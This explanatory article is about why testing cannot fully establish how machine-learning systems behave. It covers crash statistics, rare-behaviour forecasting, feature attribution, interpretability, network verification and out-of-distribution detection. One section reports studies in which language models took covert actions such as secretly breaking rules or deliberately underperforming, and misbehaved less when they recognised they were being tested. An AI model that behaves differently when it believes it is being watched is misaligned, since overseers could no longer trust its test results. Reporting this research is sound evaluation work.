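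| Share of all miles | Miles in the condition | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 170,000,000 | 1 in 57 million miles |
| 1 in 1,000 | 170,000 | 1 in 57,000 miles |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,700 | 1 in 570 miles |
| 1 in 10 million | 17 | 1 in 6 miles |

If a condition makes up one mile in 100,000, the fleet has driven only 1,700 miles in it. A perfect record over that distance is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 570 miles. By June 2026, the fleet would have driven about 2,700 miles in that condition, and a perfect record would lower the limit to one failure every 900 miles.

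Such a weakness would barely affect the average crash rate. If the cars had a serious crash every 570 miles in the rare condition, this would add one crash per 57 million miles overall. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles, so the weakness would raise the cars' crash rate by about 8% of the human rate, and the cars would still appear much safer than people.

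The average would change if the condition became more common, for example if a company expanded to a city where it makes up one mile in 100. The same car and software would then have a serious crash every 57,000 miles, about 80 times as often as those human drivers. This example is invented, and nothing in Waymo's record suggests that its cars have this weakness, but 170 million clean miles could not rule it out. 1.7 billion clean miles could, but they would still be consistent with a serious crash every 5,700 miles in the rare condition, which would mean about eight times the human rate in the new city. To learn about a rare condition, testers have to seek it out or reproduce it, as they do in stress tests.

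### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation about Waymo's record, which comes entirely from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. The record is good evidence about those roads but much weaker evidence about a mountain pass.

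The rule also assumes that trials are independent. If 1,000 cars each drive one mile through the same fog, we learn a lot about driving in that fog but little about driving in other fogs. Cars can also affect each other. In San Francisco, each car waited longer for an answer because so many others were sending requests. Counting every car as a separate trial would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence about large blackouts.

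Finally, the system must stay the same. Waymo changed its software after the blackout, so its 271 million miles do not all belong to one version. Most changes are presumably improvements, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and that fault can be arbitrarily bad. Littlewood and Strigini therefore think the only way to be highly confident in the changed software is a long failure-free run after the last change. A company that updates its software every month can never complete a run long enough to show that a failure is rare.

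### Language models that recognise tests

A language model can violate the first assumption in an unusual way, because the text of a test often differs from the text of an ordinary request. For instance, a test may describe a suspiciously convenient temptation or a company that does not seem real. If the model's behaviour depends on such differences, the test does not show how it will behave in ordinary use.

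*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

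However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers also found causal evidence that the models took covert actions less often when their reasoning contained this idea and more often when it did not. They could not rule out that better recognition of tests caused some of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. If it did, the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4% by an unknown amount.

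Anthropic reported a similar difficulty later that month in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's safety tests. In about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, the model's output included a remark that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model sometimes behaved worse. Both studies concern models from 2025, and the percentages for newer models may be quite different.

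An invented example shows how badly the rule of three can fail here. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that it does not identify as tests, and never in those that it does. It identifies 99% of tests correctly and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. Of 3,000 tests, it will fail to identify only about 30, and there is a 74% chance that it will misbehave in none of them. A tester who saw no misbehaviour would conclude that the model misbehaves at most once in 1,000 uses, when the true rate is ten times as high. Running more tests would eventually expose the misbehaviour, but the measured rate would settle at one in 10,000, a hundredth of the true rate.

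### Forecasting behaviour that has not occurred yet

Even if a model cannot recognise tests, a company may try a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this gap by using the model's output probabilities, whereas the rule of three uses only whether a failure occurred. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful text, even if it never did.

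Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is negligible for most queries, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that as a sample grows, its largest elicitation probability, p, rises such that −ln p falls approximately as a power of the number of queries. A tester can therefore fit this trend to a small sample and extend it to larger ones.

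The following invented numbers illustrate the method. The tester measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the trend predicts that 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour in about one of every seven answers.

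The researchers checked such forecasts against larger samples. They could predict the appearance of several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used for the forecast. This improves on counting failures because it can warn of a problem before the first failure occurs.

The method still relies on extrapolation, which is also how the "divisible by four" rule goes wrong in 2100. The power law has to continue beyond the sample, and an unusual group of queries that the sample missed could break it. The test queries also have to come from the same mix as the queries in use, and that mix will change when users share a successful way of extracting forbidden information. Testers must name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot forecast a failure that nobody has imagined.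 Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating by a factor of a million, 1,000 times further than the longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked.

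## Inspecting and verifying the inside of a tuned system

Anyone who can read the formula for g, one of the two programs that agree between 0 and 1, can calculate that it returns 6 at x = 3, even if nobody has run it there. This prediction requires no statistics, but it doesn't show whether 6 is the right answer.

The developer of a neural network also has the complete formula, in the form of the weights. The developer can use it to calculate the output for any input, but only for one chosen input at a time, so each calculation is another test. Predicting behaviour in an untested condition requires a statement about many inputs at once, such as "the ink around a mole does not affect this network's output" or "this controller never speeds up when the queue is long". The statement must be short enough to understand and must stay true outside the tuned range.

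### Readable rules with unforeseen results

Remy's rule tables are hard to understand even though each rule is readable. Winstein and Balakrishnan say that someone will have to reverse-engineer the tables to find out how they work. They suspect that the tables benefit from combining a limit on the window with a minimum gap between packets, but they would have to trace the rules as they execute to be sure.

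Even when a sender's rules are easy to read, their effect can be hard to predict because senders affect each other. Suppose a link can carry 10 packets at a time without forming a queue, and every sender adds 4 packets to its window if there is no queue and halves its window if there is one. A sender alone on the link will never have a window larger than 14. But if ten senders have windows that add up to 10, they will all add 4 at the same moment, and the total will jump to 50, five times what the link can carry.

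An engineer can work this out on paper for two rules and identical senders. Remy's tables have far more rules, and senders that started at different times may be following different ones. Balakrishnan told MIT News that people can think about what happens to one or two connections and design around that, but can't do the same for even a handful.

Conventional congestion control has the same problem. Winstein and Balakrishnan point out that each computer follows relatively simple rules, but many computers following them together behave in complicated ways and can become unstable. They argue that Remy's rules are more complex but produce consistent joint behaviour. Their evidence for this consistency comes from simulations, and it weakens as the network departs from the assumptions they gave Remy.

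Readable rules still have advantages. After a failure, an engineer can find out which rule each sender applied and change it. Remy counts how often the simulations use each rule, so a developer who kept those counts could list the rules that no simulation triggered. The list would show where the table is untested, but not whether those rules are harmful. A developer could not make a comparable list for a neural network's weights, because almost every weight contributes to almost every output.

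### Which inputs influenced an output

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a single output of an opaque model. It gives each input, or feature, a number that measures its contribution to that output. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by the formula 2 × income − 3 × debt, in suitable units. An average applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, and scores 0. Another applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 1, and scores 7. Her income is 2 above average, which contributes 4 points, and her debt is 1 below average, which contributes 3.

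Two popular methods extend this idea to models that are not simple sums. SHAP measures how the output changes as features switch from typical values to the applicant's own, and averages over the different orders of switching. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the applicant. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as the average applicant or, for images, an all-black picture.

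Both methods are also *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output, as 4 and 3 add up to 7. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

Even with these properties, the contributions don't show what would happen if a feature changed. In the loan example, debt contributes +3 even though more debt would lower the score. Someone who knows that the model is a weighted sum can correct for this by checking whether the debt is above or below average, but no such correction exists for more flexible models.

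Four models each have a single feature. The baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1, so completeness requires the feature's contribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

- Model A returns the feature's value unchanged.
- Model B rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls by 2 for each further unit.
- Model C rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and stays there.
- Model D falls from 1 to 0.5 at the halfway point, then returns the feature's value like model A.

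| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Contribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The feature's contribution is the same in models A, B and C, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Model D behaves exactly like A near the applicant, yet the feature's contribution in D is zero.

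### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method. In their theorem, a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly accepts the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly detects the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

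specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the small range that interests the user. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

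The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. So a rising model and a falling model can have the same attribution. A user who answers "falling" with probability h on seeing that number will be right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising one with probability 1 − h. These two probabilities always add up to 1.

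This result concerns the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation with a proof and an experiment. They prove that even for a very simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks with different random seeds on each of several standard datasets, varied one feature at a time and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features mattered. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the example could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

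Attribution still has some uses. It describes how an output differs from the baseline, and for a model known to be linear it can reveal the whole formula. The slope at a point predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter higher incomes. A hospital can remove the ink from photographs of moles and see whether the diagnosis changes. With such experiments, people can answer only the questions they think to ask, and only for the examples they use.

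The distinction matters because in practice people draw stronger conclusions than the attributions support. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero attributions that certain entry requirements had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. Model D shows why near-zero attributions do not justify that conclusion.

### Explanations that change with the seed

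An attribution can also be correct about a model and still mislead its reader about the world. Suppose a scale on a ship shows a parcel's weight plus an error due to the waves, and a second sensor measures only that error. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it needs the second reading even though that reading carries no information about the parcel. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such an input a suppressor variable and reports that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods systematically give suppressors some importance. A doctor who saw a similar result for a blood test might wrongly conclude that the test was linked to the disease.

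The explanation may not apply even to a retrained copy of the same system. *Signal or noise* compared networks trained to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) using the same data but different random seeds. All scored well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm, the correlation was 0.57. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that different starting weights lead to different but equally accurate internal solutions. If so, a hospital can learn rather little about a retrained replacement by studying the original network's maps.

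### What the internal parts represent

Researchers can also examine what happens between input and output. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. A **linear probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from these numbers. For example, a researcher can collect activations for harmful and harmless requests, then find weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. If the probe works on new requests, the activations contain information about harmfulness, but the network may not use that information to produce its answer.

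Researchers must name a property before they can train a probe for it, whereas a **sparse autoencoder** is meant to find properties that nobody has named. It is a second network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers and then reconstructs them from that list. Training penalises it for using many entries at once, so each input activates only a few. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry, called a feature, and give it a label such as "refusal" or "doctor". They can also strengthen or weaken the feature, which is called steering, to see whether the original network's output changes.

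Probes and autoencoders are themselves empirically tuned, so they have tuned ranges too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an autoencoder feature that was linked to a chatbot's refusals in chat-formatted text but failed to generalise when the same chatbot received ordinary web text. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and that steering works on some inputs but fails or has unwanted effects on others.

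An invented example from Lee and colleagues shows how a label for part of a network can fit all the training data and still be wrong. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but a translation into Spanish must choose one. In the example, all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, and one part of the network is active whenever the translation is masculine. That part could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the network will give a female doctor a masculine title, but if it represents "male", it may not. Only examples outside the training data can distinguish the two, as with f and g.

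A network doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because its training data contains one. In one popular language test, programs had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and they could often guess the answer from only one of the two. Lee and colleagues point to later work which found that networks trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on these single-sentence clues, even though the clues were in their training data. Inspecting only the data could therefore lead someone to predict the wrong failure.

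### Predicting new behaviour from the inside

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. Both were used to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages missing from the training data. The ordinary probes worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar messages. The autoencoder-based probes did well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not consider them useless. The result favours simple probes for detecting a property that developers can name and illustrate. It is weaker evidence about finding properties that nobody has thought of, which was the main attraction of autoencoders.

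Detecting something in a message is also easier than predicting what a network will do with it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, a 2025 paper by Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues, addresses prediction. They trained hundreds of small networks similar to language models on an artificial classification task that several different rules could solve. The networks followed different rules on inputs outside the training range. The researchers examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the processing of another part. Networks whose attention followed the nested structure of familiar inputs were likely to apply a nested rule to unfamiliar ones, so inspecting a network within its tuned range helped predict its behaviour outside that range.

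Strangely, this was true even of networks that still applied the rule when the researchers disabled those attention patterns. The patterns were therefore a sign of the rule but not always its cause. Such a sign can be enough to predict behaviour, but the researchers could recognise it only because they had hundreds of networks to compare and knew how each behaved on the unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a large chatbot to compare in this way.

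Lee and colleagues argue that inspection could become a form of testing if its claims met three scientific standards. Each claim must be falsifiable by experiment, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict something new. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. For example, they rate probes as reproducible but only possibly predictive.

They propose inspecting a network before deployment to decide which stress tests to build, a more modest aim than predicting its future behaviour from inspection alone. Suppose nobody has yet thought of gender bias in translation. Researchers examine a network on its training data and notice that its representations of profession and gender overlap. They then write test sentences about female doctors and check whether the overlap affects the translations. The test provides the evidence, so they don't have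 to trust their interpretation of the network. But a developer who finds no suspicious overlap has learned little, because the method may have missed one.

### Proving that a property holds

Formal verification aims for a stronger guarantee than interpreting a network does. It tries to prove that every input in a given set produces an output in a specified set. Unlike a test, which checks one input, such a proof can cover infinitely many.

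Consider a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two internal units:

u = max(0, x)

v = max(0, x − 0.5)

output = u − v

We want to prove that the output is always between 0 and 0.8. Interval calculation carries the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The input x is between 0 and 1, so u is between 0 and 1 and v is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the highest possible v from the lowest possible u gives −0.5, and subtracting the lowest v from the highest u gives 1. The range of −0.5 to 1 is too wide to prove the property.

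The property is nevertheless true, because the actual output lies between 0 and 0.5. The calculation combined a low u with a high v, although no single value of x produces both. Dividing the inputs into smaller pieces and checking each piece separately reduces this error.

| Equal pieces | Calculated range of outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 |

The proof succeeds with four pieces. The calculated range always includes every possible output, so a successful proof is reliable, but a failed one may be a false alarm, as the first row shows.

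An exact check would avoid false alarms but can take far too long. Each unit of this kind has two modes, passing its input on or returning zero. Once the modes are fixed, the network is an ordinary linear formula and easy to check. But a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, a number with 155 digits when n is 512. Some programs can rule out most combinations without examining them, but the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Dividing the inputs also takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Cutting the range of each of ten inputs into five parts produces almost ten million pieces.

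### Training a controller with a verifier

A network tuned only for average performance may not satisfy the property its developers want to prove. They can retrain it, but a verifier that returns only yes or no gives them little idea of what to change. *Canopy* describes a congestion controller whose developers used a verifier during training to address this problem. Chen and colleagues tested this controller, along with other learned controllers, against their adversary.

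*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) builds on Orca, which combines the conventional algorithm Cubic with a neural network. Cubic calculates a window, and the network periodically multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. Orca usually does well, but in one test with a varying link, Cubic calculated a window of over 100 packets and the network repeatedly reduced it to below 50, leaving much of the link unused. In another test, random errors of at most 5% in the measured delay made Orca keep sending slowly even when the delay was short.

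Yang and colleagues wrote down what the controller should do instead. For their performance property, they put queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1:

- If recent delays have all been at least 0.75, the window must not grow.
- If recent delays have all been at most 0.25, the window must not shrink.

A separate robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%. One controller was trained for each property.

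At every training step, a verifier uses interval calculation to find the range of windows that the network could choose. It then calculates what share of this range the property permits. Suppose the delay is long and the calculated change in the window is between −6 and +2 packets. The property permits the part from −6 to 0, which is 6 out of 8 packets, so the verifier's score is 0.75. A small improvement in the network raises the score slightly, so training can work towards the property gradually. The total reward is

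(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's score

where λ determines how much the property matters. In the main experiments, λ was 0.25.

When Yang and colleagues trained the controller Orca in the usual way, its reward rose while its verifier's score fell. Tuning for good average results was moving Orca away from the property the verifier checked, which the reward did not include.

### How much the certificates cover

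Yang and colleagues tested the new controllers on 22 simulated links, four of which reproduced recordings of real networks. At each step, the verifier divided the possible delays into 50 pieces and tried to prove the property for all of them. For long delays, it succeeded at 50% to 66% of steps depending on the type of link, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for Orca. For robustness, it succeeded at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

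These figures are a clear improvement, but they are far from a proof that the controller always behaves well. The verifier proved nothing at many steps, and the reader cannot tell how many of these were false alarms. The proofs also let only the delay vary, with other measurements, such as throughput and packet loss, fixed at the values the controller had just observed. A certificate therefore covers every delay in a range only for those fixed values, and a link with an unusual rate of packet loss would need its own certificates.

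The practical results were mostly good. When the measured delay contained random errors, the link utilization of the controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%, while Orca's fell by up to 18%. The controller trained for performance had shorter queues than Orca, and on links with large buffers its 95th-percentile delay was 29% to 78% lower. But verification made training take almost five times as long, and on highly variable links with large buffers the controller used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth than Orca.

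### Why feedback loops resist proof

All these properties concern a single decision. A user cares more about what happens over many decisions, for example whether a controller will use the full link again within two seconds of an interruption. Yang and colleagues' method cannot prove such properties, because every packet the controller sends affects the delays it measures next. A proof would need a mathematical model of both the controller and the network, including other people's traffic. If the model omits a kind of traffic, the proof will not apply when that traffic appears.

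Errors in the calculation also accumulate. Suppose interval calculation makes the range of possible states 10% too wide at each step, and each step starts from the result of the last. After 50 steps, the calculated range will be about 117 times as wide as the real one, and the proof will fail even if the controller is safe. More precise methods reduce the error but take longer.

Verifying each part of a system and combining the proofs is not enough to verify the whole. Farahbakhsh and colleagues showed that a server and its clients can each recover from a disturbance in isolation but still keep each other overloaded when they interact. A property of the whole system therefore has to describe how its parts affect each other.

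### Proving the wrong property

A controller that always kept its window at one packet would satisfy every property that Yang and colleagues wrote down, because the window would never grow when delays were long, shrink when they were short or respond to measurement errors. But it would leave a fast link almost empty. Yang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the ordinary reward for sending data. When they raised λ from 0.25 to 0.75, delays fell by 42%, but use of the link fell by 10.1%.

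A subtler problem caused some of the lost bandwidth on links with large buffers. The property forbids the controller from shrinking its window, but it applies only when the delay is below a fixed threshold. After a long queue, the delay takes a while to fall that far, and Yang and colleagues found that the controller reacted only once it had. The verifier could not detect this problem because the controller satisfied the property.

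Congestion control is relatively easy to verify because engineers can describe long delays and large windows in numbers. For a pedestrian detector, they can specify that changing each pixel's brightness by less than 1% must not change the answer for a given photograph, and a verifier may be able to prove it. But if the pedestrian is carrying a mattress, the brightness of many pixels changes by far more than 1%, so the proof would not cover that picture. To prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian carrying a mattress, engineers would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show one.

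## Estimating accuracy and detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

The operator of a pedestrian detector can collect the pictures it receives during use, but these usually arrive without correct labels. Similarly, a hospital with a new eye camera may take 1,000 photographs in a week, but a specialist has to label them before anyone can measure how often the network is right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use unlabelled inputs, either to estimate accuracy on a whole batch or to flag single inputs that the system may handle badly.

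### A line from old data to new

If researchers train many models for one task and plot each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on data from a new source, the points often lie close to a straight line. Most models do worse on the new data, but those that did best on the ordinary data tend to do best on the new data too. Anyone who knows the line can use a model's accuracy on the ordinary data to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

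Drawing that line requires labels for the new data, which the operator doesn't have. Agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same one, so an operator can fit the line to agreement and then use it for accuracy. For example, three pairs of networks might agree on 80%, 85% and 90% of ordinary photographs, and on 66%, 72% and 78% of new ones. These points lie on the line

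new = 1.2 × old − 30

A network with an accuracy of 88% on ordinary photographs should then have an accuracy of about 76% on the new ones.

The method fails if the networks make the same mistakes. For example, if they all identify skin cancer by the ink drawn around moles, they will agree on every photograph from a clinic where nobody draws on the skin, but miss every cancer.

The line can also slope downwards. For example, three networks might each judge some photographs by ink and the rest by the shape of the mole. Judging by ink gives the right answer for 90% of the old photographs, and judging by shape does so for 80%. At the new clinic, judging by ink detects no cancers, while judging by shape detects 80% of them.

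| Share judged by ink | Accuracy on old photographs | Cancers found at new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 40% |
| All | 90% | 0% |

The points lie exactly on a line, but the network with the best ordinary score is the worst one to use at the new clinic.

### Confidence in place of labels

Other estimates need only one model. A network that classifies pictures usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to estimate accuracy from confidence. The simplest assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. If a network's accuracy was 90% on the old data and its average confidence fell from 94% to 84%, the estimate is 80%.

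Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, instead estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds a cut-off. If the network was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs, the operator sets the cut-off at the confidence level that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceeded, say 0.6. If 740 of 1,000 new photographs exceed 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

Both estimates go wrong when a network is confident but mistaken. In fog, a network might label almost every animal a sheep with 95% confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the answers were spread over the possible categories. They found that measures combining confidence and spread generally did best, but could work poorly when some categories were much more common than others, as on a sheep farm, where a network should answer "sheep" nearly every time.

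### How well the estimates work

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of estimating accuracy on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, each representing a shift from the training data. For each method and dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

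| New data | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Fresh photographs collected like ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Sketches | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Wildlife at new camera sites (iWildCam) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tissue samples from other hospitals | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.53 | 0.05 | 1 |

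Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19, more than any other method. Most methods did well on artificially damaged photographs, which earlier studies had used most often, but less well on real changes. On three datasets, no method was effective. On the tissue samples, a hospital that used the agreement method to choose the most accurate model would have tended to get one of the worst.

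Shortcuts seem to explain many of the worst results. In one dataset of faces, most of the training pictures showed blond women or dark-haired men, and the test pictures showed blond men. The networks had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they often classified these men as not blond, with high confidence. Yu and colleagues tested each category of another dataset separately to see whether the methods fail on any narrow group of pictures. They found no such failure, which suggests that the misleading association caused the failure on the faces. Large changes in appearance alone need not make the methods fail. Nine methods worked well on a dataset with unfamiliar backgrounds, probably because the relation between pictures and right answers had changed little.

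These correlations measure only how well a method ranks the models. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points would still have a correlation of 1, so a method with a high correlation may be no use to a hospital that needs to know whether its network is right 75% or 95% of the time.

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the nuclear norm, the measure of confidence and spread that Deng and colleagues found most reliable, was effective on only seven of the 29 datasets. The two teams used different datasets. Yu and colleagues also compared models of different designs on the same data, whereas one of Deng and colleagues' two tasks was to follow a single model across many datasets. An operator who monitors one model may therefore get better results than the benchmark suggests.

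### Why every estimate needs an assumption

The same unlabelled inputs can have different right answers. Suppose a network classifies 300 of 1,000 new eye photographs as diseased. All its answers may be right, which makes its accuracy 100%. But if doctors have adopted a stricter definition of the disease, 200 of those 300 eyes may now count as healthy, and its accuracy is 80%. The photographs and the network's outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate. That estimate will be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in at least one of the cases.

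Every method therefore assumes something about how the old data relate to the new. The agreement method assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. ATC assumes that the share of inputs above the cut-off still equals the share of right answers. Unlabelled data cannot confirm either assumption, but a small labelled sample can test the resulting estimate. If a specialist labels 100 randomly chosen photographs from one week and the network is right on 80, its accuracy on that week's photographs is probably between 72% and 88%. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption about how conditions have changed. A company with 50 clinics could use the estimates from unlabelled data to decide which clinics to check first.

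### Scores for single inputs

An estimated accuracy of 80% doesn't show which answers are wrong. While the system runs, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score that is meant to flag inputs unlike those in the tuned range. It raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold, which developers often set so that 5% of familiar inputs cause an alarm.

A common score is the network's confidence, and the detector raises an alarm when it is low. Another score uses the activations in the layer before the output, which place each input at a point in a high-dimensional space. Training inputs of one category usually form a cluster there. The detector measures how far a new input is from the center of the nearest cluster, relative to the cluster's spread in each direction. If a cluster typically spreads 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, an input 5 units away in the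 first direction is ordinary, but one 5 units away in the second is suspicious.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the network's probabilities do not clearly favour one of the known labels, which can also happen with a familiar picture that shows two objects. The distance score measures whether the network's activations are unusual, but activations reflect only the features that helped the network separate its training categories. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced very similar activations. The distance score separated dogs from familiar pictures only slightly better than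 chance (0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

They also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of the OOD pictures on average. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, these scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

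### Attempts to improve the detectors

Li and colleagues examine several proposed remedies. Combining confidence with distance helped only with some networks and datasets. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar pictures improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which a good network should classify correctly.

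Developers can also add a category for "anything else", but they have to choose examples of it. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish keyboards and porcupines from an extra category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Larger networks trained on more data did better. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on the networks' activations, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even for the largest network, it could not separate the two completely. No detector that uses only those activations can avoid this remaining error.

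Theory also gives reasons for caution, because a detector must recognise inputs from a source it has never seen, and some of them may look exactly like familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to do this reliably, but also finds that some conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the existing theory is too pessimistic. Some of the negative results require one number of training examples to be enough for every possible problem, and several of these results become positive if the number may depend on the problem. However, a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive may still not know how many examples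 are enough.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject inputs that the system is about to get wrong, which they call out-of-model-scope. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector might therefore not be what an operator needs. Another network trained on the same data will probably get different inputs wrong, so it would need a different monitor.

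Guérin and colleagues distinguish detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from detecting errors. Their example is a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When they brightened the pictures, its accuracy fell to 80.4% at factor two, 55.2% at factor three and 37.9% at factor four. It is unclear at which point the pictures become OOD. If the boundary is at factor two, a perfect OOD detector will reject about four correct answers at that brightness for every wrong one, and accept all the errors on ordinary pictures. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many errors they catch, which is easy to measure on labelled data. The labelled data must still resemble the conditions in which the monitor will work.

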